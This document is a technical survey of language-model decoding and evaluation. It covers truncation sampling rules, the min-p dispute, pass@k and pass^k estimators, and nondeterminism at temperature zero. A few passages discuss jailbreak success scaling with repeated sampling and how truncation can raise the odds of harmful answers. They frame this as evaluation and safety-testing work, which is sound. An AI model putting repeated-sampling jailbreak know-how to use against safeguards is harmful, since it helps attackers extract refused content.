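*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains why discarding low-probability tokens can improve the output, even though training fits the model's probabilities to real text. It treats the model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution, in which many tokens have zero probability, and a small amount of probability spread over the whole vocabulary. Training encourages this spreading because the penalty for each token in the text is the negative logarithm of its probability, which would be infinite if the model gave that token zero. If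 1% of the probability is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, each receives 2 × 10⁻⁷, and a threshold slightly above that value removes the tokens whose probability comes only from the spreading. The best threshold varies from step to step, because good tokens can also have low probabilities when there are very many of them. The paper therefore proposes eta-sampling, which lowers the threshold when the entropy is high.

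Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that sampling only tokens above a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability. The guarantee requires a limit on the model's errors. For example, if a model never assigns an impossible token a probability above 0.001, then any token above 0.001 must be possible. But the threshold also removes any possible tokens that fall below it.

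Finlayson and colleagues recover some of these by using a known source of error, the softmax bottleneck. A model computes all its logits from one internal list of numbers, which is typically much shorter than the vocabulary, so it cannot represent every possible distribution and must give some tokens inaccurate probabilities. They work out which errors this limitation can cause, which lets them show, without relying on a threshold, that certain tokens are possible. In pilot experiments, their method beat threshold rules on open-ended text in settings close to greedy decoding.

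Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, base their rule on human language instead of model error. They propose that people tend to choose words that carry about the expected amount of information in context. The information in a token is $-\log_2 p$, and its expected value is the entropy. The rule ranks tokens by how close their information is to the entropy and keeps the closest ones until they reach a chosen total probability. If one token has probability 0.3 and 70 others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 5.2 bits. The likely token carries 1.7 bits and each of the others carries 6.6 bits, which is closer to the entropy. With a chosen total of 0.5, the rule therefore keeps 50 of the others and drops the most likely token.

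Noarov and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Top-k Decoding for Language Models*, treat truncation as an optimisation problem: find a distribution that stays close to the model's while using few tokens. If closeness means Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best distribution on a set $S$ of tokens is the model's own, rescaled, and its divergence from the original is $-\ln P(S)$. This is smallest when $S$ contains the k most probable tokens, which gives top-k. Charging a cost $\lambda$ for each token also determines k, because the total to minimise becomes

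$$-\ln P(S) + \lambda k.$$

In the four-token example with $\lambda = 0.05$, the totals for one, two, three and four tokens are 0.155, 0.130, 0.151 and 0.200, so two tokens is best. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the best choice is three tokens.

These accounts answer partly different questions. Noarov and colleagues show that top-k is optimal for someone who already wants few tokens, and the idea of a smoothed model gives a reason to want few. The accounts disagree most directly about whether to remove the most probable token. Meister and colleagues' account sometimes gives a reason to remove it, but model error does not.

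### Min-p and top-nσ

Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, proposed min-p, which compares each token with the most probable one. If the most probable token has probability $p_{\max}$ and the user sets a base value $b$, min-p keeps every token with

$$p_i \ge b \times p_{\max}.$$

Nguyen and colleagues recommend a base value between 0.05 and 0.1. They acknowledge that contrastive decoding, an earlier method, included the same threshold. In the four-token example, a base value of 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.045 and keeps two tokens, while 0.1 gives 0.09 and keeps one. Min-p keeps all 1,000 good tokens in the flat distribution. When one good token has a probability of 0.90, min-p excludes the 10,000 bad tokens that top-p admits. But when two good tokens have probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04, it drops the second, as top-p does.

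Top-nσ works with logits. It keeps every token whose logit is within $n$ standard deviations of the highest logit, where the standard deviation σ is over the whole vocabulary. A difference between logits corresponds to a ratio between probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 the rule amounts to

$$\frac{p_i}{p_{\max}} \ge e^{-n\sigma}.$$

Top-nσ is min-p with a base value that changes at each step. If the four tokens are the whole vocabulary, the standard deviation of the logits is 2.43. The second token's logit is 2.55 below the first's, which is more than one standard deviation, so top-nσ with n = 1 keeps only the first token.

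In a real model, σ depends mainly on tens of thousands of tokens that have no chance of being chosen. With n = 1, raising σ from 2 to 3 lowers the threshold from 14% of the top token's probability to 5%, even if the leading tokens stay the same. In *Min-k Sampling*, Ding, Li and colleagues criticise top-nσ for this sensitivity and propose a rule based on differences among the leading logits.

### Temperature before or after truncation

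When a user sets both a temperature and a truncation rule, the software has to apply one of them first. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, report that three widely used programs, Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, apply temperature first. Another, llama.cpp, truncates first by default. With T = 1.5 and top-p 0.95, the four-token example comes out as follows:

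| | Truncation first | Temperature first |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 0.846 | 0.779 |
| Second token | 0.154 | 0.142 |
| Third token | 0 | 0.079 |
| Rarest token | 0 | 0 |

If a program applies temperature first, the two most likely tokens have a combined probability of only 0.914 before truncation, so top-p keeps a third. One program can therefore never produce a token that another program with identical settings produces about 8% of the time.

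The effect is much larger with a long tail, as in the earlier example of one token with probability 0.95 and 50,000 others that share the rest. At T = 1, top-p with p = 0.9 keeps only the first token. At T = 1.5, if the software applies temperature first, top-p keeps that token and about 44,000 of the others. Top-p removes the whole tail only if the software applies it before temperature.

Min-p's candidate set (the tokens it keeps) grows more slowly. Temperature raises the ratio between two probabilities to the power $1/T$, so min-p after temperature keeps the tokens with

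$$\left(\frac{p_i}{p_{\max}}\right)^{1/T} \ge b, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{p_i}{p_{\max}} \ge b^T.$$

At T = 2, a min-p base value of 0.1 has the same effect as a base value of 0.01 applied to the original probabilities, and at T = 3 it has the same effect as 0.001. In the long-tail example, min-p with a base value of 0.1 would keep only the leading token until the temperature reached about 6, and would then admit all 50,000 others at once.

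Two of the rules, top-k and top-nσ, keep the same tokens at every temperature, so it makes no difference whether temperature is applied before or after them. Top-k depends only on the ranking of the tokens, which temperature doesn't change. For top-nσ, temperature divides the standard deviation and the distance from the highest logit by the same number. In the four-token example at T = 1.5, the standard deviation becomes 1.62 and the second token's distance becomes 1.70, so that token still misses the cut.

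### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves both the quality and the diversity of text, especially at high temperatures. Much of their evidence comes from Mistral 7B, a small open model, on two benchmarks: GPQA, which has difficult multiple-choice science questions, and GSM8K, which has school-level mathematics problems. They applied temperature before truncation. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with standard errors of 1 to 1.5 points:

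| Benchmark and rule | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 | T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, top-p | 29.02 | 25.00 | 24.78 | 6.47 | 0.46 |
| GPQA, min-p | 29.18 | 25.89 | 28.13 | 26.34 | 24.55 |
| GSM8K, top-p | 36.09 | 27.67 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K, min-p | 35.18 | 30.86 | 18.42 | 6.21 | 0.00 |

At T = 2, min-p scores much higher than top-p on GPQA. However, guessing among four options would give 25%, and min-p stays near that level at every temperature, so its steady score mainly shows that the outputs still contained a readable answer. GSM8K is more informative because guessing rarely works there. Min-p clearly beats top-p on GSM8K from T = 1.5 to T = 2, but it loses about half its accuracy between T = 0.7 and T = 1.5, and the highest score in the two GSM8K rows is top-p's at T = 0.7.

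The paper also included a human evaluation, in which participants rated texts for quality and diversity. It reported that min-p scored higher than top-p in all settings. The machine-learning conference ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the published data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and came to a different conclusion. They found that the original paper had left out a third of the data, the participants' ratings of texts sampled without truncation. They then made 12 comparisons, testing min-p against top-p and against untruncated sampling, on quality and on diversity, at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3. They used only the "high diversity" settings, where min-p was supposed to have its main advantage.

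Five of the 12 comparisons favoured min-p at the usual 5% significance level. With 12 tests, some can reach that level by chance, so Schaeffer and colleagues also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. Only the comparison of quality against untruncated sampling at T = 3 passed the resulting threshold of 0.4%. The original analysis had pooled all settings into a single test. These included a "low diversity" setting with p = 0.1 for top-p, which is close to greedy decoding and pulled top-p's average down.

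In the reanalysis, min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, although these are not independent because the same people rated every rule. With 53 participants, a small advantage could easily fail to reach significance, so the reanalysis doesn't show that the rules are equally good. The data are compatible with a modest benefit from min-p but too weak to support the claim that it is "consistently better".

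Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a much larger test on GSM8K. They tested nine models, each with and without further training to follow instructions, at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and with six parameter values for each truncation rule. To give every rule the same amount of tuning, they randomly drew the same number of settings for each and compared the best scores. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post, also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, that the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 versions and that top-p did better for the other three. Min-p's developers objected that the test used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. A second run with the standard format gave nearly the same result, except that min-p did better for two Gemma 2 models.

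The original evidence also included a language model's comparisons of creative writing. The original paper reported the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.01% rather than 50.14%) but the lower of two for top-p (50.07% rather than 50.43%). Min-p still leads by 1.6 points when the better result is used for both, but it had also been tried at about twice as many settings as top-p.

Nguyen and colleagues responded by adding the missing ratings to a table and withdrawing a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p. They also ran a second human evaluation, which used better settings for top-p and a complete story instead of three short paragraphs. Min-p scored higher than the other rules in some high-temperature conditions, but its scores in those conditions were lower than its scores at lower temperatures. A revised version of *Turning Up the Heat* still says that people prefer min-p.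 It defends comparisons at fixed temperatures by arguing that users commonly pick a specific temperature.

The second evaluation also applied temperature before truncation, so the effect that should favour min-p most could appear. In the first, the software truncated before applying temperature, so neither rule's candidate set could grow as the temperature rose, and the comparison left that effect out.

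Much of the disagreement depends on whether the user can choose the temperature. Comparing the rules' best scores usually selects low temperatures, where the rules hardly differ, so it provides little evidence about T = 2. A user who wants the most accurate answers can choose a low temperature and has little reason to prefer min-p, but min-p offers some protection when a user needs a high temperature, perhaps for variety. The original evidence supports this narrower claim much better than the claim that min-p is generally superior.

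### Long outputs at high temperature

Roush and colleagues tested the narrower claim on a larger scale, with 29 open models of 1 to 122 billion parameters. Three of these researchers had also co-written the min-p paper. Their main experiment tested coding agents, in which a model repeatedly runs commands and edits files, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. An issue counts as solved if the agent's changes pass the project's own tests. The right-hand columns below give the percentage of 100 issues solved by agents based on Qwen3.5-9B. The set sizes come from a separate experiment in which ten models wrote fiction. All runs applied temperature first.

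| Rule | Median tokens kept, T = 1 | Median tokens kept, T = 2 | Solved, T = 1 | Solved, T = 1.5 | Solved, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | All | All | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | About 50 | About 50 | 37 | 3 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 | About 90,000 | 36 | 1 | 0 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 1 | 14 | 35 | 50 | 16 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 | 36 | 45 | 51 |

At T = 1, the differences between rules are small enough to be noise, consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' findings. At T = 2, top-nσ solves about half the issues and top-p solves none. Roush and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 new issues. At T = 2, top-nσ solved 46% with the 9-billion-parameter model, and 62% and 53% with two larger Qwen3.5 models, while top-p again solved none. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

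One stray character can make a command fail. At T = 1.5, agents produced an average of 15 malformed commands per attempt with top-k and 6.6 with top-p, but only 0.08 with top-nσ. Top-nσ improved from T = 1 to T = 2 partly because some attempts at T = 1 reached the limit of 250 steps before submitting a solution. With a limit of 500 steps, top-nσ solved 52% of a different set of 50 issues at both T = 1 and T = 1.5.

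Roush and colleagues then tested whether high temperature harms the text by adding tokens to the candidate set or by flattening the probabilities of tokens already in it. Four models wrote 8,000-token texts, and another language model rated them from 1 to 10. In one condition, the software applied temperature before choosing the candidate set. In the other, it chose the set at T = 1 and used the higher temperature only to sample from it.

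| Rule | T = 1 | T = 3, temperature first | T = 3, truncation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 4.6 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

For min-p, truncating before applying temperature prevented the whole decline, so the tokens that higher temperatures added to the set had caused it. Top-p recovered only partly because its set at T = 1 is already large on uncertain steps, with a median of 2 tokens but a mean of 73. Top-k can't benefit because it keeps the same 50 tokens in either order, and at T = 3 the less likely ones are sampled often. Much of top-nσ's advantage over min-p therefore seems to come from using a set that doesn't depend on temperature. Min-p can also have such a set if the software truncates first.

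Top-nσ remains stable partly because, with n = 1, it keeps only one token at about half of all steps, and temperature has no effect on those steps. It is still not equivalent to greedy decoding. On competition mathematics with six models, it solved about 40% of problems at T = 1, against 31% for greedy decoding, which often got stuck in loops. But when Roush and colleagues forced ten models to write 16,000 tokens of fiction, every top-nσ output ended in a loop at T = 1, and 71% did at T = 2. They did not report how much its outputs for the same prompt differ, although variety is a common reason to raise the temperature.

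The result also depends on the model. With Gemma-4-31B, every rule solved about half of the coding issues at T = 1.5. At that temperature, top-p still kept a median of one token in forced long texts from this model, compared with tens of thousands for several other models. Roush and colleagues suspect that a limit on the size of Gemma's logits keeps its distribution peaked, but they did not test this. They used only one agent program and no human raters, though a second judge model gave very similar average ratings.

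### Outputs with probability zero

Truncation gives an output a probability of exactly zero if the rule removes any of its tokens at the point where that token would appear, so drawing more samples will never produce it. In the four-token example, a failure that starts with the third token can never occur under top-p 0.95, but it would start in 2.9% of outputs without truncation. A test that finds no such failures under top-p therefore cannot be used to estimate how often they occur without it. Reweighting the samples cannot help, because none of them contains the failure.

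Truncation can also make a failure more likely, because the probability of the removed tokens is redistributed to those that remain. With top-p 0.95, a token's probability can rise by at most about 5% (a factor of 1/0.95) at a single step. Top-k has no such limit. On the flat distribution of 1,000 tokens, top-k with k = 50 raises the probability of each token it keeps from 0.001 to 0.02. If one of those tokens starts a harmful answer, the model becomes 20 times as likely to start that answer.

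These changes complicate the use of the token probabilities that some software returns with an output, because the software may take them from the model's original distribution, before temperature and truncation. In the four-token example, it would then report 0.90 for the most likely token, although top-p 0.95 draws that token with probability 0.928. The difference is small for one token, but for an output of 200 such tokens, the product of the reported values would be too low by a factor of about 440. The reported values would also give a positive probability to an output that truncation has made impossible. A tester who uses the probability of one harmful output as a lower bound on the failure probability therefore has to calculate it after applying the full decoding setting, with the steps in the same order as in the software that generates the outputs.

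## Counting successes over repeated samples since 2021

A programmer who generates ten solutions and runs tests on each of them needs only one to work. A company that lets an AI agent issue refunds without supervision needs every attempt to work. Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples succeeds, suits the programmer, and pass^k, the probability that all k succeed, suits the company. If each independent sample solves a problem with probability $p$, then for that problem

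$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) made pass@k a standard score for generated programs. The paper introduced Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, and HumanEval, a benchmark whose problems have an average of 7.7 automatic tests each. One sample from the 12-billion-parameter Codex passes the tests with probability 0.9 on one of these problems, 0.17 on a second and 0.005 on a third. With 100 samples, at least one success is almost certain on the first two problems and has a 39% probability on the third. Over the whole benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

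### An unbiased estimate of pass@k

The simplest way to measure pass@k, which Kulal and colleagues used in 2019, is to generate k samples per problem and count the problems with at least one success. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, but noisy because each problem contributes only a 0 or a 1. Chen and colleagues instead generated n = 200 samples per problem and used all of them to estimate pass@k for every k up to 100.

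Suppose c of the n samples succeed. Any k of the samples, chosen without looking at the results, are themselves k independent samples, so they give an unbiased estimate: 1 if they include a success and 0 if they don't. Chen and colleagues' estimator averages this over every possible choice. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose k samples, and $\binom{n-c}{k}$ of them contain only failures, so the average is

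$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With n = 20, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 15,504 possible sets of five samples, and 8,568 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 8,568/15,504 = 0.447.

Putting the observed success rate into the first formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. An observed rate of 0.1 gives 1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.410, which is correct only if the true probability is also 0.1. The calculation amounts to drawing five samples with replacement, so the same failed sample can come up twice, leaving fewer different chances of success. The observed rate also varies from test to test, and the curve $1-(1-p)^5$ flattens as $p$ rises, so overestimating $p$ raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. For example, a test with no successes in 20 samples gives 0 and a test with four gives 0.672. These results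 average 0.336, although the observed rates, 0 and 0.2, average 0.1. Over many tests of 20 samples with a true probability of 0.1, this method averages 0.378, while the unbiased estimator averages the correct 0.410.

The bias shrinks as n grows, so the shortcut can make a model look better just because someone generated more samples. Sample sizes vary in practice. *PythonSaga* (2024) gives the example of StarCoder, a code model whose developers used 200 samples for open models and 20 for models they could reach only through a vendor's interface.

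### Why the best temperature rises with k

Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for a 679-million-parameter Codex model was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attribute the difference to the more varied samples that higher temperatures give, since pass@k requires only one of the k samples to be correct.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the success probabilities per sample depend on the temperature as follows:

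| | Easy problem | Hard problem | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| High temperature | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

With only one attempt, the high temperature makes solving the easy problem much less likely. After a few attempts, the easy problem is nearly certain to be solved at either temperature, so the score depends on the hard one. Greedy decoding is the extreme case of low temperature. It produces the same output every time, so pass@k is the same for every k.

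A high temperature can also reduce pass@100. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) reports this for a model with 2.7 billion parameters at a temperature of 0.8, and suggests that the outputs of a fairly good model can become too diverse to be correct. Some evaluations still fix the temperature for each k. *MultiPL-E* (2022), a benchmark that covers many programming languages, used 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@10 and pass@100. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) instead generated 1,000 samples per problem at each of five temperatures and reported the best result for each k. This is fairer to models that need different temperatures, but the scores apply to a user who already knows the best setting.

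Truncation can also limit pass@k, because drawing more samples doesn't help if truncation has removed every correct solution. Chen and colleagues truncated with top-p 0.95 throughout.

### When every attempt has to succeed

The tau-bench paper, which introduced a test for AI agents in 2024, defined pass^k to measure how consistently an agent completes the same task. The same argument about choosing samples gives its unbiased estimator:

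$$\widehat{\text{pass\^{}}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on a task has a 0.95⁸, or about 66%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row. If a tester observes 19 successes in 20 runs, the estimator gives 60%, because a random set of eight of those runs excludes the one failure with probability 12/20. Here the shortcut of raising the observed rate to the eighth power overestimates the true probability on average, because the curve $p^8$ gets steeper as $p$ rises.

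A larger error comes from averaging the success rate over tasks before taking the power. The three agents below all succeed in 95% of runs:

| Agent | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 95% of the time on every task | 66% | Almost 100% |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, and 90% of the time on the others | 72% | Almost 100% |
| Always succeeds on 95% of the tasks, and never on the others | 95% | 95% |

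Taking the power of the average gives 66% for all three agents, which is right for the first but too low for the others. The same mistake makes pass@k too high. The tester has to compute either score for each task and then average across tasks.

Pass^k also changes which temperature is best. In the example with an easy and a hard problem, pass^8 is 0.215 at the low temperature and 0.008 at the high one. So a temperature tuned for pass@100 may be a poor choice for an agent that has to work every time.

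All these formulas assume that the runs are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, also treats repeated answers to a prompt as independent trials, but warns that shared model state, rate limits or temporary server conditions can make a deployed system's answers resemble each other. Suppose an agent works perfectly except on 5% of days, when a tool it relies on is broken and every run fails. Its overall success rate is 95%, and the probability of eight successes on the same day is also 95%, not the 66% expected if runs were independent. A tester who does all the runs on one day will measure a success rate of either 100% or 0%, however many runs there are.

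### Where the power laws come from

In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested how far repeated sampling could raise scores on mathematics and programming problems. As Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, recount, the benchmark score followed a simple law over a wide range of k:

$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the benchmark. When pass@k is close to 1, the left side is nearly equal to the unsolved share, 1 − pass@k. The unsolved share therefore falls as a power law. With b = 0.5, for example, halving it takes four times as many attempts. Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024 for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce content that it is trained to refuse.

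Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the power law is puzzling. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, which falls exponentially with $k$, much faster than any power law. They confirmed the exponential decline on individual problems, using Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and several commercial models on 159 harmful prompts, and found the power law only when they averaged across problems.

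Their explanation is that the problems differ in difficulty. Let $f(p)$ be the density of single-attempt success probabilities across the benchmark. The unsolved share after k attempts is then

$$U(k)=\int_0^1 (1-p)^k f(p)\,dp.$$

For large k, the factor $(1-p)^k$ is close to $e^{-kp}$, which is tiny unless $p$ is around $1/k$ or smaller. Only the shape of the density near zero matters. Suppose that it behaves like $C p^{b-1}$ there, for some positive constants $C$ and $b$. Substituting $u = kp$ gives

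$$U(k)\approx C\int_0^\infty e^{-kp}\,p^{b-1}\,dp = C\,k^{-b}\int_0^\infty e^{-u}u^{b-1}\,du = C\,\Gamma(b)\,k^{-b}.$$

The last integral is the gamma function $\Gamma(b)$, which doesn't depend on k, so the unsolved share follows a power law with exponent b.

If all success probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally common, then b = 1 and the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is exactly $1/(k+1)$, or 1% after 99 attempts. If every problem instead had the average success probability of 0.5, the unsolved share after 99 attempts would be about $10^{-30}$. The difference comes from the few problems that are nearly impossible. When more problems have success probabilities close to zero, the unsolved share falls more slowly. For the density $f(p)=\tfrac12 p^{-1/2}$, which has b = 0.5, about 9% of problems remain unsolved after 100 attempts and 0.9% after 10,000.

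Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density near zero has this shape. The theory explains an exception found by Hughes and colleagues, where the success rate of jailbreaks on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every prompt worked on this model within the number of attempts made, so there was no group of nearly impossible prompts to slow the rise in the average success rate. If the hardest prompt has a success probability of 0.01, at most about 0.004% of prompts can be expected to have failed on every one of 1,000 attempts.

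The derivation assumes a smooth density down to zero, which a benchmark of 128 problems can only approximate. The power law must end once k far exceeds the number of attempts the hardest solvable problem needs. The unsolved share then falls exponentially, or levels off if some problems are impossible. The theory also doesn't explain why difficulties have this distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people design benchmarks to have a spread of difficulties, and that researchers pay more attention to results that show a neat pattern.

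### Predicting pass@k beyond the available samples

The unbiased estimator works only if k is no larger than n. A developer who can draw only 100 samples per problem may still want to know what happens after 10,000 attempts, for instance because many users will send similar requests. Forecasting rare failures across prompts raises a similar problem.

One approach is to compute pass@k for each k up to n, fit a line on logarithmic scales and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, give several reasons why this works badly:

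- The points on the curve all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, as ordinary regression assumes. For a single problem with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimates at all the others.
- The points have very different errors. With 100 samples and a success probability of 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.01 for the pass@1 estimate and 0.48 for the pass@100 estimate.
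- The pattern at small k may not last. If the unsolved share is $0.9/k + 0.1/k^{0.1}$, the first term dominates at the start and suggests a rapid decline to 0.09% after 1,000 attempts. The true value at that point is 5.1%, nearly all of it from the second term.

Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed estimating the distribution of success probabilities first and calculating pass@k from it. This is difficult mainly because a problem with no successes in 100 samples may have a success probability of 0.005 or 0.000005. Their method divides the range of probabilities into bins and chooses a distribution that matches the number of problems in each bin, including the lowest. On artificial data with a known power law, its relative error in the exponent was about a tenth of the regression's.

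Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this binning makes the problems look harder than they are. When they drew success probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, the fitted distribution had too much weight near zero. They therefore fit a beta-binomial model directly to the counts. The model assumes that the number of successes on each problem is binomial, and that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve whose shape is set by two parameters, α and β. They chose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. A problem with no successes is then treated as evidence of a low success probability, not as impossible.

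With α = 1 and β = 9, for example, the average success probability is 0.1 and the predicted unsolved share after k attempts is $9/(9+k)$. This share is 47% after 10 attempts, compared with 35% if every problem had a success probability of exactly 0.1. After 100 attempts, the predicted pass@k is 92%. The number of problems without a success therefore helps in estimating how much the problems differ. Near zero, a beta density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}$, so α is also the exponent of the power law.

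Kazdan and colleagues also changed how the samples are distributed. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and among equals to the one with the fewest attempts. For a simpler estimator, they prove that the ideal number of samples for a problem is proportional to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)^{2k-1}},$$

which is largest at $p = 1/(2k)$. For predicting pass@100, the most informative problems are those with a success probability of around 0.005. Extra samples on a problem with a probability of 0.25 are almost useless, because 100 attempts will solve it anyway.

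They tested the methods on mathematics problems, programming problems and harmful prompts, with 10,000 recorded attempts at each. They applied each method to only a small part of these records to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000. The new method came closest to the true curve across the models and data sets. The binned method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k, and regression often predicted success rates above 100%.

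That last failure occurs because the regression in this comparison fits the logarithm of pass@k as a straight line in the logarithm of k, and a rising line must eventually pass 100%. The law Brown and colleagues reported cannot exceed 100%, because it applies to the negative logarithm of pass@k. The comparison is therefore a weak test of regression based on their law.

The paper also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing problems adaptively, which the researchers found hard to isolate on real data. On artificial data, the adaptive method helped most when there were many easy problems and a few very hard ones. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even unlimited samples wouldn't guarantee a correct prediction, because the true distribution may not be a beta distribution. In particular, a beta distribution gives every problem some chance of being solved, so the predicted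 pass@k always approaches 100%. If a tenth of the problems are impossible, the real limit is 90%. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the researchers couldn't measure success probabilities below about 1 in 10,000, so predictions for millions of attempts remain untested.

### Ranking models

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) argue against using pass@k to rank models, mainly because the ranking is unstable when there are few samples, especially when k is close to the number of samples. They ran open models 80 times on each of four sets of competition mathematics problems and measured how many runs it took for a ranking of 11 models to match the final ranking and stop changing. On HMMT 2025, their own method took 44.2 runs on average and the best version of pass@k took about 69.5. On BrUMO 2025, the figures were 27.1 and 48.5. On AIME 2025, even their own method did not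 reliably produce a stable ranking within 80 runs.

Their method is Bayesian. It starts from the assumption that every success probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible and updates this with the results. For c successes in n samples, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{c+1}{n+2},$$

so 2 successes in 20 give 0.136 instead of 0.1. The score of a model is the average over all problems. The method also gives an interval for the score, and Hariri and colleagues recommend not declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. It can handle partial credit as well as right and wrong answers.

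Hariri and colleagues prove, however, that this score ranks models in the same order as average accuracy when every model has the same number of samples. The faster convergence therefore comes from using average accuracy instead of pass@k, and the Bayesian part adds only the measure of uncertainty. The reference ranking also ordered models by average accuracy, over all 80 runs, which favours that metric. A model with varied outputs can have a lower pass@1 but a higher pass@8 than another model, and ranking the two correctly by pass@8 would then count as an error. The experiment shows that pass@k is an inefficient way to find the model with the best average accuracy, but it is weaker evidence of how well pass@k ranks models by their chance of success in k attempts.

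Average accuracy can also be unstable. In a simulation by Hariri and colleagues, two models had true accuracies of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 runs, the better model came out ahead only 83.7% of the time, and reaching about 95% took 199 runs. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 runs of ten models on the GSM8K mathematics benchmark. In 9 of those runs, the ranking by average score differed from the ranking over all runs, but only in the order of three closely matched models. Gao and colleagues propose reporting only the differences between models that the data support, using a method that stays valid if testers check the results after every run. On GSM8K, it could decide 41 of the 45 pairwise comparisons after two runs.

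The case for pass@k is strongest when someone can check the answers. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k samples. A programmer with good tests has something close to that oracle, but most of the benefit disappears without a way to check. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one sample, and 77.5% when the tests were used to pick from 100. When the sample with the highest average log-probability per token was picked instead, the model solved 44.5%, so it got about a sixth of the possible gain over one sample.

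The check also has to be reliable, especially when k is large. If tests wrongly accept 1% of incorrect programs, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 incorrect programs will pass. Random guessing on multiple-choice questions with four options gives a pass@8 of 90%, so a high score there is no evidence of ability. Pass@k is often the right measure for harmful requests, because an attacker can try many times and recognise a useful answer. Angell and colleagues measured the share of StrongREJECT requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples, which is pass@10,000 with a harmful answer counted as a success.

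## Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

In theory, a language model at temperature zero is deterministic, because greedy decoding uses no random numbers and a model with fixed weights should compute the same logits for the same text. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) describes this as a common belief, but found that ChatGPT could still write different programs for the same task at temperature zero. Nobody had established the cause at the time, but possible explanations included rounding errors, unreliable calculations on GPUs (the chips that run most models), and the way some models divide their work among sub-networks.

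### Ten runs at temperature zero

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) tested five models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with and without worked examples in the prompt. They ran each combination ten times with temperature 0, top-p 1 and a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of the ten runs.

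The figures below are percentages of questions, for prompts with worked examples:

| Model and task | Same answer in all ten runs | Same text in all ten runs | Right at least once | Right every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, navigation | 99.6 | 46.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o, accounting | 66.7 | 4.6 | 89.0 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o, college mathematics | 50.0 | 0.0 | 88.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, college mathematics | 89.0 | 76.0 | 39.0 | 34.0 |
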